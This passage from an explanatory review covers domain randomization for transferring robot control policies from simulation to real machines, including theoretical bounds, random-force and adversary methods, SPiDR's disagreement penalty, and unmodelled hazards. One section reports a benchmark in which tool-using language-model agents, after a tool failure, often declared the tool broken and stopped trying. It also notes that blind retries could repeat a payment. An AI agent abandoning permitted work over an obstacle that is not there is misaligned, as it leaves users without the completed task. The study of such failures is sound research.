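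In a run of 1,000 steps, the best policy for the real world goes straight to the good door and earns 998 points. The trained policy can only guess, so it earns about 100 points on average, about 900 fewer than the best policy. In a run twice as long, this gap doubles. Memory doesn't help, because the robot gets its only evidence after making a choice it can't reverse. More training doesn't help either, because guessing already gives the best average score across the simulators.

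Now suppose the robot can climb out of a shaft in 20 steps. It tries the doors in turn, and each wrong one takes 22 steps. At worst it loses about 200 points, whether the run lasts a thousand steps or a million. The ten worlds are as hard to tell apart as before, and the only change is that the robot can recover from a wrong door. A dropped block or a broken leg is more like a shaft the robot can't climb out of.

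### Linear systems

Stronger results exist for a simpler kind of machine. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, plus random noise:

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B\,u_t+w_t.$$

The controller is also linear, $u_t=Kx_t$, and is chosen to minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. This is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem. The linear model describes many machines reasonably well near a balanced position, and the problem has an exact solution when $A$ and $B$ are known.

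*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the matrices $A$ and $B$, which describe the system's dynamics, are unknown. The engineer runs $N$ experiments on the real system with random commands, estimates $A$ and $B$ from the recordings, and randomizes uniformly over the values that are plausible given the data. The controller minimizes the average cost over those values. With high probability, its cost on the real system exceeds the best possible cost by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Apart from a constant factor, no method can achieve a smaller excess.

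Treating the estimate as exact achieves the same rate, but it can fail badly when data are scarce. In one of their examples, a deviation grows by 5 per cent per step if nothing corrects it, the estimated growth is 1 per cent, and the objective penalizes commands heavily. The controller designed for the estimate removes 4.24 per cent of the deviation at each step, so on the real system the deviation still grows by about 0.8 per cent per step and doubles roughly every 90 steps. Robust control, which designs for the worst plausible case, produces a controller that keeps the system stable.

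Averaging gives some of the same protection here because an unstable linear system has infinite cost. If a controller leaves even a small fraction of the sampled systems unstable, its average cost is infinite, so good performance on the rest can't make up for rare failures, as it could for the gripper's failure on the oily block. In simulated tests, domain randomization stabilized the system with fewer experiments than designing the controller from the estimate alone, and with more data it overtook robust control. Fujinami and colleagues have not proved the early advantage, and their proof requires more experiments for domain randomization than for the plain estimate.

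The range of plausible values has to shrink as data come in, because their bound includes a term proportional to the variance of the randomization distribution. If the range keeps a fixed width, no amount of data removes that term. This fits Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum result, where a wider range always hurt performance once there were measurements.

The theorem assumes that the real system is linear, that the controller observes its full state, and that the randomized region is narrow and centered on a good estimate of the system's parameters. It does not cover structural mismatch between the simulator and the real system. Fujinami's team acknowledges this and adds that robustness to wrong models is a key explanation for the method's success in robotics.

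Xu and Tran (2026) write in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that, to the best of their knowledge, all known bounds on the gap under domain randomization rely on at least a finite set of actions. Chen's theorems do, but the linear result, published a year before their paper, allows commands of any real value. Xu and Tran's own controller still lacks a guarantee. Chen's theorems don't cover it because it can set the motor voltage anywhere between −10 and 10 volts, and the linear result doesn't cover it because swinging a pendulum up on a cart is far from linear.

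### Whether training finds the best average

Chen's team assumes that training finds the policy with the best average performance across the simulators. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines when gradient descent finds that policy for linear systems. Gradient descent improves a controller in small steps that each lower the average cost.

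For a single linear system, the method can't get stuck, because any controller that small steps cannot improve is already the best one. Fujinami's team proves that roughly the same holds for an average over several systems, provided that the sampled systems are similar enough and the starting controller stabilizes all of them and performs reasonably well on them. The similarity condition is extremely strict. Even in the most favorable case, the matrices of any two sampled systems may differ by no more than about 0.000002. The team describes this condition as a technical requirement of its analysis, so training may well succeed with much more varied systems, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

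Finding a starting controller that stabilizes every system can be difficult. One remedy is to begin with a very low discount factor, so that even a poor controller has a finite cost, and to raise the factor gradually as the controller improves.

Training also uses a finite sample of worlds, so a policy can fall short of the best possible average performance over the whole distribution. Muratore and colleagues, who named the simulation optimization bias, estimate this shortfall by comparing a candidate policy with the best policy for a sample of $n$ worlds. On average this overestimates the shortfall, so it errs on the side of caution, and the estimate shrinks as $n$ grows. Their algorithm uses the estimate to decide when to stop training. The estimate covers only worlds drawn from the training distribution, so it doesn't measure how well the policy will work on a robot outside that distribution.

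### Ranges fitted to data

The bound divides by the probability of drawing a simulated world close to the real one, so an obvious way to tighten it is to draw more often from that region, as DROPO does. Fickinger and colleagues analyzed an idealized version of DROPO that fits a single normal distribution over the simulator parameters.

They prove that as the recordings accumulate, the center converges to the real robot's parameters and the spread converges to zero. With unlimited data, the method therefore becomes system identification, with no randomization left. For any chosen distance $\varepsilon$, a finite number of recordings is enough to put more than half of the draws within $\varepsilon$ of the real robot. Putting $\nu=1/2$ into Chen's lemma then bounds the loss by $2C+L\varepsilon$, compared with ten billion times $C$ in the ten-parameter example. The proof gives no rate, so an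 engineer can't use it to work out how many recordings are needed.

It also needs recordings that contain enough information to determine the parameters. If the robot only ever pushes a box across the floor at a steady speed, a 1 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a 2 kg box with a coefficient of 0.2 both take 3.9 N to push, so the recordings can't distinguish them. The fit then converges only to the set of values that match the data equally well. If the policy later has to lift the box, the weight it was trained for could be wrong by a factor of two.

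Fickinger's team also has a bound for a robot that is outside the family:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{real}}\le\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{train}}+4H^{2}\Delta.$$

$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{train}}$ is the policy's loss in the fitted simulator, which the theorem treats as a single world with averaged physics. $\Delta$ is the largest disagreement between the real and simulated next-state probabilities over all states and actions, from 0 for none to 1 for no overlap. In a run of 1,000 steps, the added term alone exceeds the trivial limit of 1,000 unless $\Delta$ is below 0.00025, and that has to hold even in states the robot never visits. $\Delta$ also measures overlap and ignores distance. If the simulator and the robot are both free of randomness and their next positions differ by a hair, $\Delta$ is 1. ANYmal's walk through mud, with no mud in its simulator, is far beyond anything this bound covers. (*SPiDR*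 has a bound on how far a simulator can understate safety costs.)

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) drop the assumption about the real world altogether. In *Learning When to Stop*, they prove guarantees for arbitrary changes in physics by allowing the policy to stop. They study imitation of an expert, without domain randomization. The learner gets full demonstrations from the training environment, plus recordings from the new environment that show the expert's states but not the actions. It collects the policies that match the demonstrations, lets one of them act, and stops it as soon as any of a small panel of the others disagrees.

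A symmetry argument shows that a small panel is enough. If 21 policies are drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that a particular one disagrees before all the others is at most 1 in 21. Twenty checkers therefore keep the rate of late stops on the recordings below 5 per cent, however long the task. With enough data, the policy rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the stop, so it suits a car that can pull over but not a robot in the middle of a stride.

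## Allowing for physics the simulator lacks: random forces, adversaries and cautious training

Most robots can't simply stop when they meet an effect that their simulator lacks, so engineers usually train them with a crude substitute for it. This can work because the missing effect influences a policy only through the forces and sensor readings it produces, as with ANYmal in the mud.

### Rough models of known effects

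When engineers know what physics a simulator lacks, they can add a rough version of it. OpenAI did this for its robot hand, which performed much worse without the additions. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba, 2020) lists five of them: late commands, noisy commands, backlash in the motors, "wind" to represent air moving around the cube, and a cube that sometimes freezes in place. The freezing represents the cube jamming against part of the hand. The simulator doesn't model the screw holes or sharp edges the cube might catch on. It just stops the cube from moving, and the policy has to cope when the fingers push and the cube stays still.

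Zhang's team trained policies with only late and noisy commands, then tested them in nine simulators that had none of the five effects, the same two, or all five. To measure how unfamiliar each simulator was, they trained a second network on the same data as the policy to predict the next state, and recorded its error in predicting motion in the test simulator. This error rose quickly as the team added effects, and the policy's performance fell almost linearly as the error rose. Training with two effects evidently did not make the other three harmless. But the test can't show how much of the drop came from leaving those three out of training, and how much came from a hand being harder to control when its cube keeps jamming.

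The prediction error can also help judge policies for a real robot, using only recordings of earlier runs. Zhang and colleagues did this for policies trained with automatic domain randomization, using about 500 recordings from real hands. In one training run, the error fell from 80.7 to 61.6 between two checkpoints, and the average number of turns on the real hand rose from 1.55 to 3.35. Over the next day and a half the ranges kept widening, but the error barely changed and the average rose only to 3.95, a gain that could be chance. In another run, the ranges widened, the error got worse and the real hand did slightly worse, though that drop could also be chance. Widening the ranges of the listed parameters did not reliably bring the simulator closer to the real hand.

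### Random forces

An engineer who doesn't know what physics the simulator lacks can apply random forces instead. In random force injection, the simulator adds a random force or torque for each way the robot and its object can move to the right-hand side of the equation of motion given earlier for walking robots. It draws new values at every step, with an average of zero. The physical parameters can all stay fixed.

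In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared random forces with richer methods on a real robot arm that had to reach for a point, push an object and slide an object. They first fitted the simulated arm's motion to the real arm's and estimated friction from typical values for the materials. Full domain randomization required ranges for 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task. Some combinations made the simulator behave destructively, and the effect of changing one range depended on all the others. Random forces needed only 7 to 13 ranges, plus 2 to 7 more if the team added sensor noise and delay.

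The simple method did at least as well as full randomization and matched more elaborate policies that used memory to adapt or tried to identify the physics during a run. The team allowed at most two rounds of adjustment after seeing a policy run on the real arm, so the comparison measures what each method achieves with limited tuning. With months of tuning, full randomization might have done better. Valassakis and colleagues argue that published successes with it often depend on this kind of tuning, and that the papers underplay it.

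One explanation for why random forces help is that they push the simulated robot into a wider variety of states, so the policy practices recovering from states it would not otherwise reach. A policy with memory can't use past forces to predict the next one, because the forces are independent of each other.

That independence also limits what the forces can imitate. Suppose a 1 kg puck receives a random force between −2 and 2 N, redrawn a hundred times a second. The pushes mostly cancel, and after one second they typically change its speed by about 0.12 meters per second. A steady drag of 1 N that the simulator lacks would change it by 1 meter per second. Holding each random force for half a second raises the typical change to about 0.8. The difference is unimportant while the robot can see the puck and keep correcting its motion, but it matters once the puck is out of reach and the robot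 can no longer correct it.

### Forces that depend on what the robot is doing

Most of the physical effects a simulator lacks are systematic. For example, a dry gear drags at the same angle every time, and a motor weakens whenever it turns fast. Two common methods generate disturbances with this kind of regularity.

An *adversary* is a second network that chooses the disturbing forces and trains at the same time as the policy. Its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, so training looks for

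$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\alpha}\;J(\pi,\alpha),$$

where α is the adversary and the engineer caps the forces it may apply. Pinto and colleagues named this approach "robust adversarial reinforcement learning" in 2017. It finds combinations that random pushes rarely produce. If a robot topples only after ten sideways pushes in the same direction, random pushes to the left or right will do it once in 512 sets of ten, while an adversary can learn to do it in every episode. The policy pays for this with the caution that comes from any worst-case objective. *SPiDR* adds that such contests between two learners are considerably more complex to design and implement. The cap is also hard to set, because a strong enough adversary knocks the robot over every time and leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

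Generating the forces with an untrained network takes less computation. The network maps the robot's state to a small force, using random weights that the simulator sets at the start of each episode and keeps until the end. One set of weights might resist the knee whenever it bends past a certain angle, as a binding gear would. Because the weights stay fixed, a policy with memory can detect the pattern and adjust. Cha and colleagues add disturbances of this kind to a simulated humanoid's joint torques.

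Both methods can imitate only the effects that their outputs can cause. A network that disturbs joint torques can imitate a sticky gear, a weak motor or a soft floor, but it can't add a reflection to the robot's camera image.

### Varying something else

Ordinary parameters can also compensate for an effect that the simulator gets wrong, as they did in a simulated test of DROPO by Tiboni and colleagues. The simulator made the torso of a one-legged hopper 1 kg too light, and DROPO could adjust only the other three masses. It fitted them to about eight seconds of recordings from a hopper with the true masses. The table shows the fitted masses, with their standard deviations, and those found by a competing method that always fits single values.

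| Body segment | True mass | DROPO | Single values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 3.53 kg | 2.53 kg, not adjustable | 2.53 kg, not adjustable |
| Second | 3.93 kg | 4.71 ± 0.67 kg | 4.02 kg |
| Third | 2.71 kg | 3.18 ± 0.21 kg | 3.59 kg |
| Fourth | 5.09 kg | 4.39 ± 0.83 kg | 4.85 kg |

Both methods assigned more than half of the missing kilogram to other parts of the body, and the single values gave a total mass slightly closer to the true hopper's. Yet policies trained on the single values did much worse on the true hopper, while those trained on DROPO's ranges did almost as well as a policy trained on the true hopper. DROPO widened its ranges because no one set of the three masses could reproduce all the recorded motion. When the simulated torso had the correct mass, the ranges fitted to the same recordings shrank almost to nothing. A third method, which fitted much wider ranges, produced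 policies that succeeded but hopped more slowly.

The error in this test was strictly a parametric mismatch, a wrong value for a parameter that the experimenters had ruled out varying. A hopper with a heavier thigh moves rather like one with a heavier torso, but a model without a wake has nothing that closely resembles a tail shedding vortices.

In *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020) varied a robot's leg dimensions, which engineers know precisely. They trained some policies for a simulated four-legged robot, the Laikago, with each leg segment between half and one and a half times its true length, and others with the usual variation in dynamics, such as masses and motor behavior. They then tested every policy on the standard robot with five changes that neither kind of training had included. The figures are returns, each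 from the best of three policies.

| Test | No randomization | Varied dynamics | Varied leg lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged simulator | 9,458 | 8,346 | 9,141 |
| Front left leg at half power | 597 | 8,010 | 7,463 |
| Motors that weaken with speed | 4,980 | 5,635 | 5,112 |
| Shifted joint zero points | 79 | 220 | 5,401 |
| Elastic floor | 1,636 | 1,122 | 5,795 |
| Floor that the legs sink into | 1,368 | 508 | 7,305 |
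| Average of the five changes | 1,732 | 3,099 | 6,215 |

Training with varied dynamics helped with a weak leg but hardly at all with anything else, and on both soft floors it did worse than no randomization. Varying leg lengths helped on soft floors even though every training floor was hard. Exarchos and colleagues suspect this is because leg length enters nearly every term of the equations of motion, including the effect of each contact force, whereas friction matters only when a foot is close to sliding. They say this explanation still needs testing. They ran the experiment only in simulation and on one robot.

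They also trained policies that received the leg lengths as an input. On the test robot, whose legs had not changed, they entered false lengths and searched for the ones that worked best. With the true lengths, the policies scored 477 on the sinking floor. With the lengths found after 30 trial runs spread over three policies, they scored 7,375. The search was in effect using the input to choose among different ways of walking.

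### Several physics engines, and simulators learned from data

A simulator's physics engine computes motion and contact. Engines use different methods to solve for contact forces and step time forward, and changing one engine's friction setting will not reproduce another's method. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one policy in three engines at once (Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis). Their software matches friction, masses and motor settings across the engines as far as possible, so the remaining variation comes largely from the engines' methods.

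The policy had to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid copy 14 human movements, and a run failed if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a meter. In a fourth engine, MuJoCo, its success rate was 52.8 per cent higher than that of a policy trained only in Isaac Sim. The policies also ran on a real G1 with no further training. The simulated comparison didn't use parameter randomization, so it doesn't show how much training in several engines improves on training in one engine with well-chosen randomization ranges.

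Lei and colleagues also present a theorem that a mixture of engines has a smaller reality gap than any single one. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every engine in it, which is most of what the theorem is meant to establish. The proof also uses the best possible mixture, which an engineer could find only by knowing the real physics.

The assumption can fail. Suppose a foot always slides 5 cm in reality, but 2 cm in one engine and 6 cm in another. An even mixture is wrong by 3 cm half the time and 1 cm the other half, an average of 2 cm, while the second engine alone is wrong by only 1 cm. The theorem's measure is the error in the worst situation, and mixing reduces it when the engines are wrong in different situations. If one engine is 4 cm out when a foot lands and correct when it pushes off, and the other is the reverse, each has a worst error of 4 cm, but an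 even mixture has a worst error of 2 cm. No mixture can correct for something that every engine leaves out, such as the way a floor sinks.

Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings, and they have no friction or mass settings to vary. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, randomized such a simulator with dropout, which switches off some of a network's units at random. They trained the simulator with 5 per cent of its units off. They then switched off a different 10 per cent at every step while a policy practiced in it, so each step ran in a slightly different simulator.

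The "real" worlds in their tests were two computer games. In a car-racing game, policies trained in an ordinary learned simulator scored 388 on average, those trained with dropout scored 610, and an expert trained in the game itself scored 885. Dropout made the simulator less accurate, and a policy trained in the same kind of network with all its units on scored −36, about as badly as random steering, so the gain came from the variety. Wellmer and Kwok suspect that a policy can exploit the errors of one fixed simulator, but not those of thousands. Dropout also had to be used while the simulator was learning. When it was added only afterward, the switched-off units changed the simulated game so much that policies trained in it scored −43.

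Dropout varies the predictions of a network that has learned only from recordings. There is no particular reason to expect it to produce events that the recordings never contained, such as the falls missing from the learned ANYmal simulators.

### Whether practice with some disturbances helps with others

All these stand-ins rely on a policy trained on one set of disturbances being able to cope with another. The leg-length experiment tested this directly, and so did *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). That study applied domain randomization to software agents, which are language models that complete tasks by calling other programs, known as tools.

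The team listed 22 disturbances that occur in deployed systems and sorted them into four groups:

- altered text, such as typing errors in the user's request
- confusing extra tools, some with the same name as the right one
- misleading information about a tool's cost or speed
- failures while a tool runs, such as a timeout or a refused login

A small model was trained on examples disturbed in the ways listed in the first three groups, with running failures left out. It scored 64 per cent on undisturbed tasks, about the same as a model trained on clean examples. When the first tool call failed, it recovered in 41 per cent of cases, against 32 per cent for the other model.

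Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. After a failure, the model trained on clean examples often wrote that the tool seemed to be broken and didn't call it again. This happened in 47 per cent of its unsuccessful attempts and 34 per cent of the other model's. The benchmark counts a recovery whenever the model calls the right tool again, so retrying was enough for all six kinds of failure. But if a payment had gone through just before the timeout, retrying could repeat it.

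In a further test, the researchers left misleading information about tools out of the training data, then tested models on it. A model trained on clean examples chose correctly in 18.8 per cent of these cases, and one trained on altered text and extra tools did so in 23.0 per cent. When a training set of the same size included misleading information, the figure was 30.3 per cent. Training on other disturbances therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from including misleading information.

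### A safety limit that randomized training breaks

The methods so far aim to make a policy cope with whatever it meets. *SPiDR*, from a team at ETH Zurich, Caltech and Johns Hopkins, tries to keep the policy away from situations where the simulator may be wrong. It separates safety from performance by giving every step a *cost* as well as a reward, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The policy must maximize the average reward while keeping the average total cost below a limit $d$.

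Randomized training can apply the limit to the average cost over its simulators, but the earlier *SPiDR* example shows how this can fail. A robot acts once, choosing left or right. It then spends the rest of the run either in a busy zone, where every step brings one point of reward and one unit of cost, or in a quiet zone, where it gets neither. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost of reaching the busy zone is 99, and the limit is set at 50.49.

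| Choice | Chance of the busy zone, every simulator | Chance, real robot | Average cost, simulators | Average cost, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 51% | 52% | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Right | 50% | 51% | 49.50 | 50.49 |

Left earns more reward and just meets the limit in every simulator, so training picks it. On the real robot, left breaks the limit and only right is safe. The simulators are all wrong by one percentage point in the same direction, so reweighting them would not change the choice. The example also works with an error of a thousandth of a point if the limit is adjusted to match, which is why *SPiDR* can say that the simulators may be arbitrarily close to reality.

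However, the overrun shrinks along with the error, so the example doesn't show that a tiny mismatch causes great harm. It does show that a policy using its whole allowance in simulation has none left for any mismatch, and that a small error at one step can grow when its consequences last for the rest of the run.

### Charging for disagreement

*SPiDR* bounds how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

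$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_{\xi}(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average cost in the simulators. $D_{\xi}(s,a)$ is the distance between the next states of simulator ξ and the real robot after the same action in the same state, averaged over the situations that arise when the policy runs in simulation. $L_C$ is the most that the future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

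In the two-zone example, the bound is exact. Moving from the quiet zone to the busy one raises the future cost from 0 to 100, so $L_C$ is 100 and the factor in front is 9,900. The only mismatch is 0.01, at the first step, which has a hundredth of the total weight. The second term is therefore 9,900 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.99, the amount by which the real robot broke the limit.

If engineers knew $D$, they could add it to the cost during training, and any policy that met the limit with the addition would meet it on the real robot. They can't know $D$ without measuring the robot, so *SPiDR* substitutes the disagreement among simulators. Each training step goes as follows:

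1. The policy acts in its own simulated world, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. From the same state and with the same action, $n$ other copies of the simulator, each with different random parameters, also compute one step.
3. The algorithm calculates $v(s,a)$, the variance of the copies' predictions, added up over all the quantities in the state.
4. It records the cost of the step as $c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and discards the extra predictions.

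Suppose four copies predict that a car will be moving at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 meters per second. The variance is 0.035, so this step has a higher cost than one where all four predict 1.1. In simulated tests, eight copies were enough to keep the cost within its limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly. The disagreement tended to be large where control is difficult. For a pole balancing on a cart, it peaked near the upright position and grew with the force of the action. For a four-legged robot, it jumped when the robot stumbled or flipped.

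The proof that $\lambda v$ is a large enough penalty needs several conditions. The most important is bounded mismatch: the probability distribution of the real robot's next state must be close to the average of the simulators' distributions. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the real robot can do something that has zero probability in every simulator. Most other proofs make the stricter assumption that the real robot matches one of the simulators exactly. The future cost must also change smoothly with the state, which is doubtful at the edge of a cliff. Finally, the copies must disagree by at least a minimum amount, $c_3$, in every state. The multiplier on $v$ in the proof is $2/c_3$, so the smaller this minimum is, the larger λ has to be.

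### The race car and the robot dog

The team tested the method on a remote-controlled car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving its area, and the penalty for hitting an obstacle was larger at higher speed. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it received a penalty of 1 for each step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. For each method, the team trained policies from five random starting points, then tested each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

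Policies trained with plain domain randomization stayed within the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within it in simulation and in reality. The Go1 result was the same with a different learning algorithm.

Cautious training did little harm to performance in these tests. On the car, the penalized policies did better at the task itself, because the unpenalized ones drove fast and often overshot the target. On the Go1, both kinds lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot.

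The team also compared SPiDR with RAMU, an algorithm that trains in a single standard simulator but weights its estimates toward bad outcomes. On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. This is weak evidence against worst-case methods in general, because RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomization. The team thinks that this is the main reason it failed and that the two could be combined. On four standard simulated tasks, RAMU and SPiDR did about equally well.

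Two simpler remedies also failed. Training with a stricter limit than the real one reduced the cost on the real car, but even a training limit of zero did not bring it low enough, partly because the algorithm could not find a policy that met that limit. A stricter limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate. Widening the randomization did not solve the problem either. In a simulated version of the car task, the team stretched the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy trained with plain randomization still broke the limit.

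The team needed some trials on the real machines to choose λ. It started with the largest plausible value and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the limit. This is sensible because the earliest trials are the most cautious, but choosing a large enough first value requires some prior idea of how wrong the simulator is. The limit also applies to the average cost over many runs, so a rare run can still have a very high cost.

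The simulated car task is the best evidence that the penalty can help with missing physics. The training simulator did not model the forces between tire and ground, but the test simulator did. Among the methods compared, only SPiDR stayed within the limit. No copy could represent a skidding tire, but the copies differed in throttle strength. They probably disagreed most when the car was driving hard, which is also when tires slip. The penalty slowed the car for a reason unrelated to tires, but slowing down was also the right response to the missing tire forces.

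This depends on the missing effect being worst in the same situations where the copies disagree. Suppose part of the floor is wet and none of the copies contains water. They all predict that the car will grip there as it does on the dry floor, so they disagree no more on the wet patch than elsewhere. In general, if no randomized parameter affects a hazard, the penalty for it is zero. The proof doesn't cover this case because it requires the simulators to allow whatever the real car might do. Raising λ doesn't help, since it only multiplies disagreements unrelated to the water.

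## Whether it protects against hazards the simulator leaves out

An *unmodelled hazard* is a way to cause harm that the simulator cannot produce or does not count as harm, such as a wet patch that no copy of the simulator contains. Engineers hope that randomization will protect robots from these hazards too, since randomized policies have coped with mud, gloves and chip packets that their simulators lacked. Whether this hope is reasonable depends on how the simulator leaves the hazard out.

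### Four ways to leave a danger out

A simulator can model the right quantity but never include its dangerous values. If a humanoid trains on floors with friction coefficients from 0.1 to 1.6, wet ice with a coefficient of 0.05 is outside that range. Lee expects randomization to help when real conditions fall within or near the trained variations, and Kovalev and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees they will. How far outside the trained range a robot still works depends on the margin that training left. The A1 robot dog walked with twice its heaviest training load, but the gripper trained on friction down to 0.3 drops a block at 0.29.

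A simulator may also leave out an effect that resembles one it includes. A gust of wind, for example, shoves a walking robot sideways, as do the random pushes used in training. Cha and colleagues trained humanoid policies in simulation with random disturbances to the joint torques, then tested them in a simulator that added a spring to every joint. Training had included no such springs. Each had a stiffness of 250 newton-meters per radian, so a joint that moved 0.2 radians from its starting angle met 50 newton-meters of resistance. The policies from every training run kept walking.

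Other effects the simulator leaves out resemble nothing it includes. For example, the tendons of a real robot hand wear with each pull and eventually snap, while a simulated hand can repeat a movement a million times without wearing.

Finally, a simulator may produce the harmful event without penalizing it. When a simulated hand squeezes an egg, the software calculates the force on the shell, but if the reward depends only on lifting the egg, the policy receives no penalty for a force that would have crushed it. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) points out that most simulators don't measure damage and that tests of robot manipulation usually define success as reaching the goal. A policy can therefore score well by doing things that would break the object or the robot.

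### The argument that variety protects

The best argument for protection needs four premises:

1. Training in varied worlds teaches a policy to adapt in general, beyond the variations it practiced on.
2. The hazard reaches the robot through forces or sensor readings that training varied.
3. The hazard gives some sign before it does harm.
4. The robot can recover from the harm, so a first mistake is not final.

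The ANYmal robot met all of these conditions when it walked in mud, because its foot began to sink before it lost its balance and a stumble did no lasting damage.

OpenAI's simulated hand gradually improved after one of its joints locked, which gives the premise about adaptation some support. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) found a less encouraging result, also in simulation, in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*. They weakened random joints by multiplying each command by a "health" value between 0 and 1. One policy trained with sound joints and another with weakened ones. A third also received an estimate of every joint's health, which a separate network calculated from the last ten observations and commands. The table gives average returns for the walking robots and success rates for the arm, all with weakened joints.

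| Task | Trained with sound joints | Trained with weakened joints | Weakened joints and a health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 robot dog, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, two-legged, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Variety alone helped the robot dog, barely helped Cassie and did nothing for the arm. The health estimate helped much more, but the network that produced it had learned from the true health values, which existed only because the researchers had put the fault into the simulator. The tests also used the same kind of fault as the training. On the walking robots, the health value scaled how far a joint's target moved from its default angle, so a joint with a health of 0 held that angle firmly. The experiment doesn't cover a motor that loses power and lets its joint go limp.

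Even a policy that adapts well adapts only toward what its reward included. The gripper with a slip sensor learned to start at 8.2 N and ease off until the block began to move, so it would crush an object that breaks at 8 N before finding the right grip.

The premise about forces and readings holds for wind and ice but fails for the tendon. A defender might answer that engineers can represent wear with quantities a simulator does have. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) describes a stress test that does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, representing gear wear as extra friction and slack in the joints, and bearing wear as extra give. The wear can affect all seven joints of an arm, only those near the base, or only the elbow.

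This simulates a worn robot but not the process of wear. Each test sets the severity in advance, and the policy's actions don't make it worse. A policy trained this way could learn to work with worn gears, but the training would not teach it to move in ways that reduce wear. Domain randomization in general has the same limitation, because it draws its parameters without regard to the policy's behavior, even though that behavior causes wear and heat.

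The argument also assumes that a hazard gives warning, and only some do. Wind tilts the robot's body before toppling it, and a foot may slide a little on ice before it slides a lot. But a fraying tendon can pull as well as a sound one until it breaks, and glass gives no sign before it cracks. A paper cup gives warning by buckling, but the policy must also respond correctly. The readings from fingers closing on a buckling cup may resemble those from a slipping block, and the policy has learned to respond to slipping by squeezing harder.

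A simulator starts every episode with an intact robot and intact objects, so training treats permanent damage the same as any mishap that loses the same number of points. *Physical AI* notes that a real failure may damage an object or leave the robot somewhere from which it can't continue its plan. Chen and colleagues' guarantee also fails when a mistake can't be reversed. Engineers can penalize permanent harm heavily, but only if they have thought of it and the simulator can detect it.

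Of the four examples, therefore, only wind easily meets every premise. Ice may also meet them if the robot detects the first slip and a fall doesn't break it. The tendon fails at least two. When the fingers crush the egg, they sense an ordinary contact force, which training may well have varied, but the policy hasn't learned which forces to avoid.

### Two warehouses and one policy

There is also a general argument against protection. Suppose two warehouses are identical except that one has a rotten floorboard, and no copy of the simulator contains rotten floorboards. Training produces a policy from the simulator $f$, the randomization distribution and the reward $r$:

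$$\pi=\mathrm{Train}\big(f,\;p(\xi),\;r\big).$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the floorboard, so training gives the same policy for both warehouses, apart from chance differences between runs. Widening $p(\xi)$ changes the policy in the same way for both, so the robot cannot learn to avoid the board, however wide $p(\xi)$ is.

The same policy can behave differently in the two warehouses. If it has memory, for example, the robot might sense the board sagging and step back. But its response depends on what the policy learned in training from sagging or something like it. If the board gives no sign until it breaks, the robot behaves identically in both warehouses until then.

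Another objection is that engineers can fit the ranges to recordings from the real building, as SimOpt and DROPO do with recordings from a robot. The two warehouses might then lead to different ranges and different policies. But the recordings would have to contain some trace of the rotten board, so somebody would probably have to walk the robot over it first. The simulator would also need a parameter that could account for the board's effect.

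The argument shows only that the danger itself had no influence on what the policy learned. The robot could still avoid the board by luck, and some ways of training make this more likely.

### A shortcut that looks best at every width

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route that earns half a point per trip or a shortcut that earns 1 point. The shortcut has a hidden 1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 points, perhaps because a forklift sometimes comes through a blind doorway. Its true value is

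$$1-0.01\times 1000=-9$$

points per trip. The simulator has no forklifts. Its copies may differ in floor friction, load, motor strength and lighting, but if the policy can manage the shortcut in all of them, the shortcut earns 1 point in every copy. Training picks it whether the ranges are narrow or wide.

Randomization can make the outcome worse. Suppose the shortcut begins with a steep ramp, and a policy trained at a single friction value slips at the foot of the real ramp on nine trips out of ten. It gives up on those trips and earns nothing. It passes the doorway on only one trip in ten, so it loses 0.9 points per trip on average. Training on a wide range of friction values closes the reality gap on the ramp, as intended. The robot then climbs the ramp and passes the doorway on every trip, so it loses 9 points per trip on average.

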